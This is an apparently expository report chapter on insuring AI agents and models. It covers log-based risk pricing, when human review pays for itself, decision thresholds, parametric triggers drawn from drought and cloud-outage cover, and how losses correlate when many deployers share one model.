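In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu and colleagues go further and price each task from its own log. Their method has six steps:

1. Software sorts each logged action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo. Reading scores 0, editing a file that has saved earlier versions 0.10, sending an outside message 0.80, completing a payment 0.90 and permanently deleting something 1.
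3. The action also gets scores for its reach (how many files, records or people it affects), the agent's uncertainty, its position in the task, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The action's risk is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted average of these four scores.
4. The task's risk is 60% of the average across all its actions plus 40% of the average across the riskiest ones, so that a long run of harmless steps can't hide a dangerous one.
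5. A formula converts the task's risk into a probability of failure.
6. The insurer combines this probability with the value of the customer's assets, the deductible and the limit. It reduces the expected claim if the log would be weak evidence of what caused the loss.

In one example, an agent fixes some code that handles dates and then makes a bulk change to a live database. Eight of its ten actions are reads or checks and score zero for risk. The code edit scores 0.081 and the database change 0.621, for an average of 0.070. The task's risk is 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290, which the formula converts into a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is higher, at $12,324, mostly because it includes a charge for very bad outcomes.

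The 22.1% comes from the formula's default settings, not from counts of failed database changes. With the same settings, a task in which the agent has only read files gets a 4.7% chance of failure, which seems much too high. An insurer would have to fit the formula to real failures before using it.

Xu and colleagues tested their prices on 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for every customer missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on the logs missed it by only $569. But the researchers also chose the rules that produced the losses and the logs. They gave each task a probability of failure, generated its log scores from that probability with some random noise, and then used the scores to estimate the loss. This guaranteed that the scores would be informative, and real logs may be much less so.

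The single price was also a weak baseline. In the paper's scenarios, the expected claim averages $75,200 for financial tasks and $300 for document tasks. An insurer could stop document customers from subsidizing financial ones by setting a separate price for each kind of work, without reading any logs.

The researchers also used the scores to decide which of 1,000 real coding tasks a person should review. Reviewing 18.8% of the tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069. Stopping every deletion, database change and financial action meant intervening in 25.7% of the tasks and left that average higher, at $5,018. The logs were real, but the researchers again used their own rules to assign the dollar losses.

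A more direct test checked whether the score could predict failure in 5,000 real coding tasks. It had an AUC of 0.637, meaning that a random failed task had a 63.7% chance of scoring as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing would give 50%, and a neural network trained on the sequences of actions reached 67.6%. The score therefore predicts failure, but weakly. The test also covered failed tasks rather than insurance claims, and many failed coding tasks cause no financial loss. In customer service, failed tasks may even score as less risky than successful ones, because an agent can fail a customer when company rules stop it from acting, leaving a log of harmless steps.

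An expert checked the suggested labels for 300 of the coding logs and accepted 295 unchanged, but the final audit fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. These results support the general approach more than the dollar amounts.

Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task and restricted permissions. This is sensible, because an agent that switches between issuing refunds and rewriting payroll systems doesn't build up a comparable history. Insurers still need capital even when their prices are accurate. In the researchers' simulations, premiums that included a modest charge for extreme losses covered the period's claims and expenses only 23.8% of the time. A much larger charge raised this to 79.8% but drove away buyers. A fault shared by every customer would need separate treatment.

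### When a human review pays for itself

A premium only moves a loss to the insurer, but a person who checks an action before it happens may prevent the loss. Checking every action would give up much of the benefit of automation. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend a review only when it prevents more in expected claims than it costs:

share of losses prevented × chance of a loss × (loss − deductible) > cost of the review

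Suppose a task has a 0.2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and the policy has a $5,000 deductible. The expected claim is 0.002 × $45,000, or $90. A $30 review that prevents 80% of such losses cuts the expected claim by $72, so it is worth doing. If the chance of a loss is 0.05%, the expected claim is $22.50 and the review cuts it by $18, less than the review costs. The review breaks even when the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,200.

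If a deployer has 10,000 tasks a year and 1,000 of them carry the higher risk, reviewing only those 1,000 costs $30,000 and saves $72,000. Reviewing all 10,000 costs $300,000 and saves $234,000.

The deployer has to know which tasks are risky, though. If it reviews the 1,000 tasks with the highest scores, at least 22% of them must be risky for the reviews to pay for themselves. Picking at random would give 10%. If the scores of risky and safe tasks follow bell curves of equal width, a score with an AUC of 0.637 would give about 20%, so this deployer would lose a little money by relying on it.

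The 80% is also uncertain. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that underwriting and pricing may have to change as human safeguards on autonomous transactions become less effective. An employee who has approved 300 correct refunds in a row may stop looking closely at them. Even for the riskier task, the $30 review stops being worthwhile if it prevents less than a third of losses.

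The rule also counts only the insurer's claims. Suppose the chance of a $50,000 loss is 0.1%, and the policy pays at most $20,000. On average, the review saves the insurer $16 and the deployer $24. Neither would pay the full $30 for it, although it saves them $40 together. The insurer could require the review and reduce the premium by up to $16.

### Requiring a decision threshold

Some models give each case a score, and the deployer chooses a threshold above which it acts. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, a paper they have since revised, show that this choice can greatly change the largest losses from the same model. Their main example is a model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary follow-up, while a missed cancer can lead to an expensive lawsuit. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the hospital should flag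 a scan when:

chance of cancer > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed cancer)

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the most correct answers. This treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally costly, so the model flags a scan only if cancer is more likely than not. In the worst scenarios for routine screening, however, a missed cancer costs 82 times as much as a false alarm. The hospital should then flag any scan with more than a 1-in-83 chance of cancer, about 1.2%.

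The table compares the two approaches for routine screening and for diagnostic tests on women with symptoms or an abnormal scan. The tail loss is the average annual loss in the worst 5% of scenarios.

| Setting | Threshold chosen for | Scans flagged | Cancers found | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Accuracy | 0.01% | 1% | About $39 million |
| Screening | Lowest tail loss | 15.9% | 67% | $22 million |
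| Diagnostic | Accuracy | 11.9% | 61% | About $40 million |
| Diagnostic | Lowest tail loss | 71.0% | 98% | $10 million |

The screening comparison exaggerates what an insurer could gain in practice. Only 0.8% of the women screened have cancer, so a model can be right more than 99% of the time by flagging almost nobody, but no hospital would use it that way. The diagnostic comparison is more realistic. In it, the accurate threshold has about four times the tail loss.

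Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose making the threshold a condition of cover. The deployer would provide a signed record of its settings and log each score with the threshold used. The insurer could audit these records and refuse claims from decisions made at a threshold other than the agreed one. Auditing the records is much easier than checking whether a doctor is being careful.

Strictly requiring a particular threshold can leave some buyers worse off. A screening service that has already chosen the threshold with the lowest average cost would have to pay for thousands of extra follow-ups under the required one. In the paper's example, this expense outweighs the benefits of the insurance. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore suggest letting the premium vary with the threshold.

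Buyers should also ask whose costs the threshold is meant to reduce, because the proposed policy pays for lawsuits but not for follow-up examinations. Under the paper's basic assumptions, the insurer expects to pay about $15 for a false alarm and $5,000 for a missed cancer. An insurer minimizing only its own claims would want a follow-up for every scan with more than a 0.3% chance of cancer, and other people would pay for most of those examinations.

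The analysis uses losses from assumed scenarios and covers only models that make yes-or-no decisions. But agents have comparable settings, such as the largest refund they can issue without an employee's approval. An insurer could require a cap of $200 and check the log to see whether the deployer kept to it.

### Lessons from telematics

Motor insurers already price from records of use, a practice called telematics. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) describes two versions at Lemonade. In Arizona, Washington and Oregon, customers pay a base rate plus a few cents per mile. In seven other states, the price depends on how they drive. An insurer could similarly charge for each refund an AI agent issues, as in the per-mile policy, or set the price by scoring the agent's logs, as in the policy based on driving.

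Lemonade (2026) announced in January 2026 that it would charge about 50% less per mile when a Tesla's Full Self-Driving system was engaged. The system still needs human supervision. According to Carrier Management (2026), Tesla supplies the data that separates these miles from the ones people drive themselves. Lemonade can therefore charge different rates for the two kinds of miles, even for the same customer and car.

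How large the discount should be is less clear. Tesla's own insurance takes up to 10% off for drivers who use the system for more than half their miles. At Lemonade, a driver who used it for 60% of their miles would save about 30% of the mileage charge. The two products aren't directly comparable, but Tesla presumably has at least as much data as Lemonade.

Drivers may also use the system mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. The discount would then partly reflect the safer roads, and it would become too large if drivers started using the system in town to save money. An insurer would have the same problem if it based a discount on an agent's record with $20 refunds and the deployer then let the agent issue $2,000 refunds.

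Lemonade expects to cut its rates further as Tesla updates the software. Waiting for each version's claims before cutting rates would be safer, since an update can also make a system worse.

Some insurers use simpler measures. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that the Chinese insurer CPIC covers humanoid robots by the day, week or month. Days are easy to verify, but they don't measure how much a robot works each day.

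*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that foundation model providers share data with insurers much as Tesla does. A provider could report which model version a deployer is running, whether the deployer has switched off the content filter, how often its agent makes payments, and whether the agent stops for human approval when it should. It could also report that a customer-support agent has started giving financial advice. An insurer that knew the version could tell when its old test results no longer apply, at least for updates that come with a new version name.

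The report, whose lead publisher AIUC sells AI insurance, also argues that monitoring customers reduces losses. It points out that the best-performing 25% of large cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole. But the report chose those insurers by that same measure, so they would have paid out a smaller share even if monitoring had no effect.

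### Privacy, missing logs and missing reasons

A refund agent's logs contain customers' names, purchases and complaints, and those of a law firm's agent may contain clients' secrets. Insurers that ask for copies may meet resistance, since *AI Agents' Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes unease about how much agents can already see. Motor insurers have met similar resistance. Bill Powers of the telematics company CMT told an industry conference that drivers share their location with delivery apps but balk at being scored by insurers (Insurance Business, *Consumers trust pizza drivers more than insurers, says CMT's Powers*, 2026).

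A deployer can protect its customers' privacy by sending the insurer only monthly totals, such as the number of refunds in each size range, and releasing full logs only after a claim. The totals are enough for the insurer to charge by type of task. If the insurer wants to score individual actions, the deployer can run the scoring software on its own servers, and an independent auditor can check a sample.

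Deployers also have reasons to hide their logs. A bad log can raise the premium, and an injured customer's lawyer may use it in court. A deployer might delete logs early or give its riskiest tasks to an agent outside the policy. It could also stop an agent just before a dangerous action and restart it with a clean record. Xu and colleagues suggest a clause to counter this, under which the insurer would use the risk score from just before the restart.

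The policy should require a second copy of the log somewhere the agent can't reach, perhaps with the provider, because an agent that wipes a company's server may wipe its own records too. Without a second copy, the insurer couldn't fairly refuse every claim that comes without a log, since the accident itself may have destroyed it.

Even a complete log may not settle a claim. Xu and colleagues consider logs strong evidence when the agent deleted a file or made a payment. If a person followed the agent's advice, an expert may have to work out whether the advice caused the loss. Logs are least reliable when an attacker planted instructions or when people and agents made the decision together. Pricing from logs therefore suits an agent that issues refunds better than a chatbot that only gives advice.

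A log can also record that an agent refunded $5,000 but not why. The insurer can estimate how often such refunds happen without knowing the reason, but the reason affects whether the policy covers the loss and whether it will happen again. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says investigators should ideally have the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. But this reasoning is becoming less informative, because leading models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing it out.

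Investigators can instead rerun the task with one thing changed. If removing a sentence from the customer's message stops the agent from issuing the $5,000 refund, that sentence probably triggered it. They should run the task many times both with and without the sentence, because a model's answers vary by chance. They can do this only while the provider still offers the version of the model that made the mistake.

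## Policies that pay on a measured trigger

An insurer can avoid most of this investigation by agreeing in advance to pay a fixed sum when a measurement crosses a set threshold, whatever the reason. Insurers call this parametric cover. The more common kind, indemnity cover, pays for the buyer's actual loss, up to a limit.

Suppose a shop loses sales whenever the model behind its chatbot is unreachable. Under indemnity cover, the shop has to show what caused the outage, that the policy covers that cause, and how many sales it lost. If it instead has a parametric policy that pays $200,000 when the model is down for 12 hours, it only has to show that the outage lasted that long.

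Actuarial Review's *Indexing the Future* dates the modern form of this insurance to the 1990s, when energy companies bought contracts that could pay out after an unusually warm winter or cool summer. Worldwide premiums rose from $11.7 billion in 2021 to an estimated $16.2 billion in 2024.

### What a trigger needs

A good trigger has five properties:

- It is a quantity that two people measuring separately would agree on.
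- The person who measures it doesn't gain or lose from the result.
- Neither the buyer nor anyone else with money at stake can easily manipulate it.
- The insurer can estimate how often it will fire.
- It usually fires when the buyer has a loss, and rarely at other times.

The contract should also say what happens if the data stop arriving. *Liberty Mutual Re and Celest.Science explore parametric trigger data fallback* (Willard, 2026) reports that a reinsurer began working on this problem in October.

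Parametric cover suits an opaque model because nobody has to find out why the model failed or whether anyone was negligent. It also fixes the size of the payment, so the insurer does not have to estimate how much a claim will cost.

The insurer still has to estimate how often the trigger will fire. If it expects a 12-hour outage in 3% of years, the expected payment is 0.03 × $200,000, or $6,000 a year. If such outages actually happen in 6% of years, the insurer will pay $12,000 a year on average, however clearly the contract defines an outage.

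A trigger outside the buyer's control also reduces moral hazard. If the shop installs a backup model and loses no sales during a long outage, it still receives $200,000. Under indemnity cover, most of the benefit of the backup would go to the insurer. Adverse selection shrinks too, because careful and careless shops that rely on the same model are equally likely to be paid. The insurer can charge them the same price without driving the careful ones away.

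### Basis risk

The main drawback is basis risk, the risk that the payment doesn't match the buyer's loss. One form of it is that the buyer gets nothing when the index is below the threshold, however large the loss. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026) treats this as the defining feature of parametric insurance.

Suppose the trigger fires in 3% of years, the buyer has a $200,000 loss in 2% of years, and both happen in 1.2%. Over 1,000 years, the results would average:

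| | Trigger fires | Trigger doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer has a loss | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Buyer has no loss | 18 | 962 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The policy pays nothing for eight of the 20 losses (40%), and 18 of its 30 payments (60%) come in years without a loss. The fair premium, before loadings, is $6,000. Those 18 payments account for $3,600 of it, leaving $2,400 for protection against losses.

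An indemnity policy that paid for all 20 losses would have a fair premium of $4,000, so the parametric buyer pays 50% more for 60% of the protection. The buyer also keeps any payments that arrive without a loss, but a business that wants insurance usually doesn't want to pay for the chance of receiving those. Parametric cover with this much basis risk makes sense only if indemnity cover is unavailable or carries very high loadings.

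A smaller payment can help. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025), a theoretical comparison of the two kinds of cover, cites Maier and Scherer's result that basis risk is lowest when the payment is a kind of weighted average of the buyer's losses in the cases where the trigger fires. In this example, the buyer loses $200,000 in 40% of those cases and nothing in the rest. If underpaying is as bad as overpaying by the same amount, the best payment is $80,000, with a fair premium of $2,400. If underpaying is three times as bad, the best payment is about $133,000.

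Real losses also vary in size. A 12-hour outage might cost the shop $20,000 on a quiet Tuesday and $500,000 on the busiest day of the year, so a fixed payment between those amounts would be too large for the first loss and too small for the second.

### The failed trigger in Malawi

In 2015 the government of Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer linked to the African Union. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, the premium was $4.7 million, and Malawi would receive up to $30 million if a drought affected more than 1.39 million people.

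A computer model used satellite measurements of rainfall to calculate whether a standard maize crop would have had enough water. It then used any shortfall to estimate, without a direct count, how many people were affected and how much it would cost to help them.

The rains were poor, and the president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May, an official assessment found that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The policy paid nothing because the insurer's model estimated that 20,594 people were affected, all in two central districts, although the south was worst hit.

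African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the satellite data agreed with rain gauges on the ground and that the model had worked as designed. The mistake was assuming that farmers grew a maize variety that takes 120 to 140 days, when many had switched to one that takes 90. Unlike the slower variety, the faster one had no time to recover from a dry spell if rain came later. When the insurer corrected the variety in the model, the estimate rose to 2 million people.

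The insurer then amended the policy and announced a payment of about $8.1 million in November. The money arrived in January 2017. Malawi had planned to receive any payment in May so that it could start distributing food by August. The payment covered only about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of responding to the drought, though the policy could not have covered more than 8%.

ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance for poor countries, and African Risk Capacity rejected the charity's findings, according to VOA. Both agree that the crop assumption was wrong, but they disagree about how the payment came about. A senior official told Reeves that the insurer's staff had refused to review the decision, so the government had to appeal to the board. The insurer told Reeves that there was no negotiation, only an agreement to change the crop.

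The policy had no procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. The insurer therefore had to choose between refusing to pay a buyer with an obvious loss and rewriting the contract after the event. Rewriting it was kinder, but an insurer that might do so can't price the policy from the trigger's frequency alone.

According to Reeves, the insurer suggested that the people who set up the drought model had concentrated on matching past droughts and overlooked how farming had changed. An insurer could make a similar mistake with AI by fitting a trigger to last year's chatbot errors, which could miss the losses of deployers that have since allowed the same AI model to issue refunds.

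Malawi didn't renew the policy for the following season, but it later bought drought cover again. AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024) reports a payment after that year's drought.

### Insurance against cloud outages

The closest existing precedent for AI is insurance against failures of cloud services, the rented computing that many businesses run on. Parametrix monitors these services and also designs and sells insurance that pays when they go down.

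In August 2026 the insurer AIG launched such a policy with Parametrix, as an addition to its American cyber policies. According to Artemis' *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*, the cover starts after two hours of downtime, with no deductible after that, and a formula sets the payment based on the length of the outage and its potential financial impact. Parametrix supplies the data by monitoring more than 750 data centers and 9,000 technology providers. Ordinary cyber policies typically require an outage of eight to 12 hours, according to Dyson (2024), so AIG's policy should cover many more outages.

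Parametrix's policies have already paid claims for a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that disrupted thousands of companies on October 20, 2025. FF News' *Parametrix Policyholders’ AWS Outage Claims Already Paid*, which reads like a company announcement, reports that Parametrix told brokers within 24 hours which clients were affected. The clients confirmed that they had losses, and Parametrix aimed to complete the payments within two weeks. Asking for confirmation makes the cover slightly less parametric, but it should prevent some payments to businesses that lost nothing.

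Even the length of an outage can be disputed. According to AWS, errors in its DynamoDB database service lasted from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. Pacific time. Customers then couldn't start new virtual servers until 10:37 a.m., and some of the new servers had connection problems until 1:50 p.m. A policy that pays by the hour after a two-hour waiting period would pay for 52 minutes if it counted only the database errors, and for about 12 hours if it counted everything until the connection problems ended.

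A trigger can also leave out the part of the system that fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Parametrix put the insured losses at $540 million to $1.08 billion, according to Artemis. But Parametrix's own cloud policies paid nothing, because the cloud services were still running. Its chief executive, Jonathan Hatzor, told Dyson the company was working on cover that would include other service providers.

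The reinsurer Hannover Re uses the same kind of trigger in Cumulus Re, a series of catastrophe bonds. If a specified disaster happens, the bonds' investors lose some or all of their money, which goes to Hannover Re. The latest bond, described in Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026), provides $35 million of cover for 12 months. It pays after a sustained outage at AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in specified American and European regions. The contract sorts these regions into three tiers, each with its own payment formula.

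The earlier bonds provided $13.75 million in 2024 and $20 million in 2025, and neither paid out (Araullo, 2026, *Parametrix issues largest Cumulus Re cat bond for cloud risks*). Sources told Artemis that the 2025 bond required an outage of 24 hours, longer than the AWS failure that October. Artemis also reports CyberCube's estimate that the failure would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million. A reinsurer could therefore have had claims from an outage and received nothing from the bond. This is reasonable if the reinsurer bought the bond only for much larger disasters.

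Two years without a payment provide almost no evidence of how often the bond will pay. Even if the trigger had a 50% chance of being met each year, there would be a one-in-four chance of no payment in two years. Parametrix has better evidence because it has recorded thousands of shorter outages and can study how quickly outages become rarer as they get longer. But it has to assume that this pattern continues up to 24 hours.

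Parametrix helped design the bond and also calculates whether it should pay, so investors have to trust its measurements. It would be safer to let a second company check the raw data. Another weakness is that the bond measures only hours. Reinsurance News' *Critical cloud outage risk remains significant despite decline in occurrence* reports that total downtime fell in 2025, although every major cloud provider still had at least one damaging outage.

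### The Mosaic and Munich Re policy

In February 2026 the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic launched a policy with Munich Re for companies that sell AI tools. The policy uses a measured trigger but pays actual losses. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, gives the limit as 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars.

Dennis Bertram, who leads Mosaic's underwriting of AI risks, gave sample thresholds in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*:

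- A property valuation model is accurate to within 10% of the final sale price.
- A quality-control system detects 95% of defects.
- A fraud detector identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

Each threshold comes from a guarantee the vendor has already given its customer. If the model's past results make the guarantee look realistic, the insurer writes the threshold into the policy. If later results miss the threshold, the policy pays what the vendor owes its customer under the guarantee.

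Souter reports in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* that Bertram calls the cover indemnity-based but "parametric-like". The measurement determines whether the policy pays, so nobody has to allege negligence or explain the model's errors, but the amount depends on what the vendor owes. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that regulators are comfortable with the product because insurers already cover contractual payment obligations in other fields.

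Suppose a fraud detector's vendor promises that it will catch 98% of fraudulent payments, and agrees to pay the customer $500 for each one missed beyond the allowed 2%. In a month with 10,000 fraudulent payments, the detector catches only 97%. It misses 300, which is 100 more than allowed, so the vendor owes the customer $50,000 and the insurer covers that amount. A purely parametric policy might instead pay a fixed $200,000 for the same failure, which would leave the vendor with a $150,000 profit and an incentive to miss the target.

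The vendor has almost no basis risk because the policy and the guarantee use the same threshold, but the customer may have a lot. If the missed frauds cost the customer $900 each on average, the extra 100 cost $90,000, while the vendor pays it only $50,000. The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* notes that such losses can exceed the cost of the software, so a guarantee that only refunds the price could leave the customer with most of the loss.

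A guarantee can avoid this by covering the actual loss. Munich Re describes a company called Barker, which values luxury goods that borrowers offer as security for loans. Barker promises to pay the difference if its valuation is wrong, and Munich Re insures that promise.

The threshold also has to capture the errors that cause losses. Souter gives the example of a mortgage lender that makes bad loans because a model consistently overvalues properties. Suppose the guarantee allows errors of up to 10%, and the model values every house 9% too high. A lender that intends to lend 90% of each house's value would lend $294,300 on a house worth $300,000, or about 98% of its real value. If prices then fell and borrowers defaulted, the lender could lose heavily even though every valuation was within the guarantee. A second threshold for the average error would catch this.

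The results can be harder to check than the sample thresholds suggest. To know whether a detector caught 98% of frauds, somebody has to know how many frauds occurred, including any that nobody noticed. Estimates of house prices can be checked against sale prices only for houses that sell. Quality control results are easier to verify, because an inspector can check a random sample of approved products for defects.

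The policy doesn't cover outages, data breaches or negligent deployment, which are left to other kinds of insurance. It works best for models whose answers can soon be checked against real outcomes. A chatbot that gives refund advice has no outcome like a sale price to check against, so someone would have to grade its answers.

### Possible triggers for AI failures

The Geneva Association reports that some insurers are trying policies that pay a preset amount when a specific AI failure occurs. It is difficult to find a measure that rises when AI causes losses and that nobody with money at stake controls.

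**Outage hours** are the easiest to measure. A monitoring company can send a model a short request every minute and record when it gets no reply. Parametrix (2024) reported that ChatGPT had more than 50 interruptions in 2023, lasting 2.5 hours on average, and suggested that insurers could build parametric cover on this kind of data. A policy that paid after two hours of downtime might have paid many times that year, so insurers would probably need a longer waiting period to keep the premium affordable.

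The provider controls the model's availability, but it has little reason to cause an outage just to trigger someone else's insurance. It has more reason to describe an outage as minor. Leung and colleagues count providers' status pages and reports on past failures as partial evidence of how often failures occur, but the insurer should use an independent monitor to decide whether to pay.

The downtime trigger pays nothing for wrong answers from a model that stays online. If a faulty update makes the refund chatbot promise $100 too much to each of 1,000 customers, the shop may owe $100,000 and collect nothing. If the provider notices the fault and shuts the model down for 12 hours, the shop collects $200,000 even though it avoids most of the false promises.

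**Withdrawal or rollback**, where the provider takes a model out of service or returns to an earlier version, is closer to what deployers fear. A public announcement is dated and easy to verify. But the provider decides whether to make one, and a provider that expects lawsuits may prefer to fix a fault quietly. Vasilyev found that a model's behavior can change without any visible sign.

The contract would have to exclude routine retirements, because providers often announce these in advance and deployers could buy cover just before a payment they knew was coming. The contract would also need to define a rollback, since a provider could replace a model with a "new" version that closely resembles the old one. Insurers would have few past withdrawals to price from, and those would reflect companies' decisions as much as their models' reliability.

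This trigger misses errors that come from the deployer's own instructions and faults that the provider repairs without withdrawing the model. The payment also bears little relation to the damage, since a shop would receive the same $200,000 whether the faulty version had been answering customers for a day or for three months.

**The error rate on a held-out test** is the only one of these triggers that directly measures wrong answers from a model that is still online. A held-out test uses questions that the provider and deployer haven't seen. As with retests after an update, the test has to be large, because a small one can miss a decline in accuracy or trigger a payout by chance.

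Suppose the chatbot normally gets 1% of questions wrong. If an independent tester asks it 10,000 new questions a month and the policy pays when at least 150 answers are wrong, false alarms are very rare and the test nearly always detects a doubling of the error rate. But at 10 cents a question, asking the questions costs $12,000 a year, twice the fair premium in the earlier example, and grading the answers costs extra.

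The deployer can also manipulate the trigger by making its own product worse. It could switch off the model's reasoning to save money, then collect $200,000 when the error rate rises. The tester could prevent this by testing the provider's model with fixed settings, but the policy would then not pay for errors caused by the deployer's real settings.

An overall error rate can hide a serious failure for one group of customers. If 3% of questions are in Spanish and the error rate on them jumps from 1% to 10%, the overall rate rises only to 1.27%, well below the threshold. An earlier set of drought contracts in Malawi had this problem. Reeves writes that they used a national average and never paid during four years that included droughts, because enough rain always fell elsewhere in the country. Separate thresholds for each language would help, but they need more test questions and make false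 alarms more likely.

**A count of reported incidents** would be based on losses that have already happened. But the people who file and accept reports control the count, and policyholders could be among them. A deployer that stands to receive $200,000 would have a reason to report every odd answer it could find.

The count can also rise because more people use the model, so the trigger could fire even if each use had become safer. Dividing the count by usage would correct this, but the provider may be the only one who knows how much people use the model.

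Public reports also arrive late and miss many losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers build a shared database from public and private incident data, which could make the count more reliable, especially if someone verified each report. The count would still measure other companies' incidents, so a shop with an unusual problem would receive no payout.

For a deployer worried about wrong answers, a design like Mosaic's looks better than a fixed payment triggered by any of these numbers. If the held-out test showed that the model had failed, the policy could pay the refunds the shop owed, up to a limit. The shop would have to document its refunds, but nobody would have to explain the model's behavior. The shop would still need ordinary liability cover for a single expensive mistake, which may not show up in an error rate.

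Fixed payments suit an insurer with many policyholders better than they suit one shop. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* points out that basis risk can average out across a group once a shared trigger fires, if the remaining differences between members are independent. Suppose a trigger fires for a model that 1,000 insured shops use, and each has an independent 40% chance of losing $200,000. One shop will lose either nothing or $200,000, but the insurer's total loss will usually be between about $74 million and $86 million. An $80 million payment to the insurer would fit that loss fairly well. If the trigger measures the wrong thing, as it did in Malawi, the insurer could owe its policyholders about $80 million and receive nothing.

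## Pooling deployments that share a model

When an insurer sells many policies for the same model, the differences between policyholders' losses after a failure average out. The risk of the failure itself does not, because the model either fails in a given year or doesn't, however many policies the insurer sells.

### Why a bigger pool stops helping

When losses are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. Dividing the total loss by the number of policies, N, gives the average loss per policy and divides the variance by N²:

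variance of the average = N × variance of one policy / N² = variance of one policy / N

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 independent policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. The expected loss is $1,000 per policy. The standard deviation is about $9,950 for one policy and about $100 for the average of all 10,000.

Now suppose all the policyholders use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that it develops a fault that makes 20% of them claim. In other years 1% of them claim, as before. The expected loss rises to 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $20,000 = $1,190 per policy, and the variance of the average has two parts:

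variance of the average = (expected variance of one policy once the kind of year is known) / N + q(1 − q) × (mean loss in failure years − mean loss in ordinary years)²

Here q is the yearly probability of a shared failure. The first part of the variance comes from individual policyholders' luck, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The second part comes from the difference between years with a shared failure and years without one. Any quantity that takes one value with probability q and another otherwise has a variance of q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the two values. N doesn't appear in this part, so selling more policies can't reduce it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* derives the same limit for a faulty model update.

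In this example the gap is $19,000, and the second part is 0.01 × 0.99 × 19,000², or about 3.57 million. Its square root is about $1,890.

| Policies | Standard deviation of the average, independent losses | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $995 | $2,170 |
| 1,000 | $315 | $1,920 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $1,890 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $1,890 |

The 10,000 policies now spread risk only as well as about 33 independent ones would. Yet the correlation between any two policyholders' losses is 0.03, so an insurer that compared customers in pairs would probably conclude that their losses were unrelated.

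The standard deviation also doesn't show how lopsided the losses are. Claims total about $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and about $200 million in the remaining year. A new insurer has a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without a shared failure. It would then estimate an expected loss of $1,000 from its records and charge $190 too little, even before adding the cost of holding enough capital to survive a $200 million year.

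Reducing the number of policyholders that one fault can affect lowers the standard deviation more than reducing the chance of a fault by the same proportion. The standard deviation falls to about $1,340 if the chance of a shared failure is halved, but to about $900 if the share of policyholders who claim is halved from 20% to 10%. The expected loss is nearly the same in both cases.

Both the 1% and the 20% are hard to estimate. Leung and colleagues point out that a fault in a shared model, unlike a hurricane, has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions, finds no historical losses from AI catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly customers' losses are correlated. It suggests borrowing estimates from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model releases.

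### What a large pool reveals

Insuring many users of one model helps the insurer learn about that model much faster than any single deployer could. A deployer with a 1% yearly chance of a claim would wait 100 years, on average, for its first one. In an ordinary year, 10,000 such deployers produce about 100 claims, enough to show that the ordinary claim rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%.

Wrong answers appear sooner than claims. In the earlier example, detecting a rise in a chatbot's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% took about 18,500 questions before an update and 18,500 after it. A deployer that checked ten answers a week would need 35 years to check the 18,500 answers after the update. If 10,000 deployers each checked ten a week and shared the results, they would reach that number in less than two days.

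The insurer could then warn all the policyholders who use the model. If a fault would cause 2,000 claims spread evenly over 30 days, but they all turned off the affected feature after three days, there would be only about 200. Repairs also spread quickly. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which discusses insurers' own use of such models, notes that when a provider fixes a defect, every company that adopts the corrected version benefits.

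Pooling results works only if the deployments are similar. Results from a thousand refund chatbots are of little use for pricing a payroll agent, even if they all run the same model. Xu and colleagues prove that pricing from an agent's logs will very probably beat a single price per product once the insurer has enough comparable tasks. The number of tasks needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features the insurer uses to set the price. If the logs explain half as much of the variation in claims, the insurer needs about four times as many tasks.

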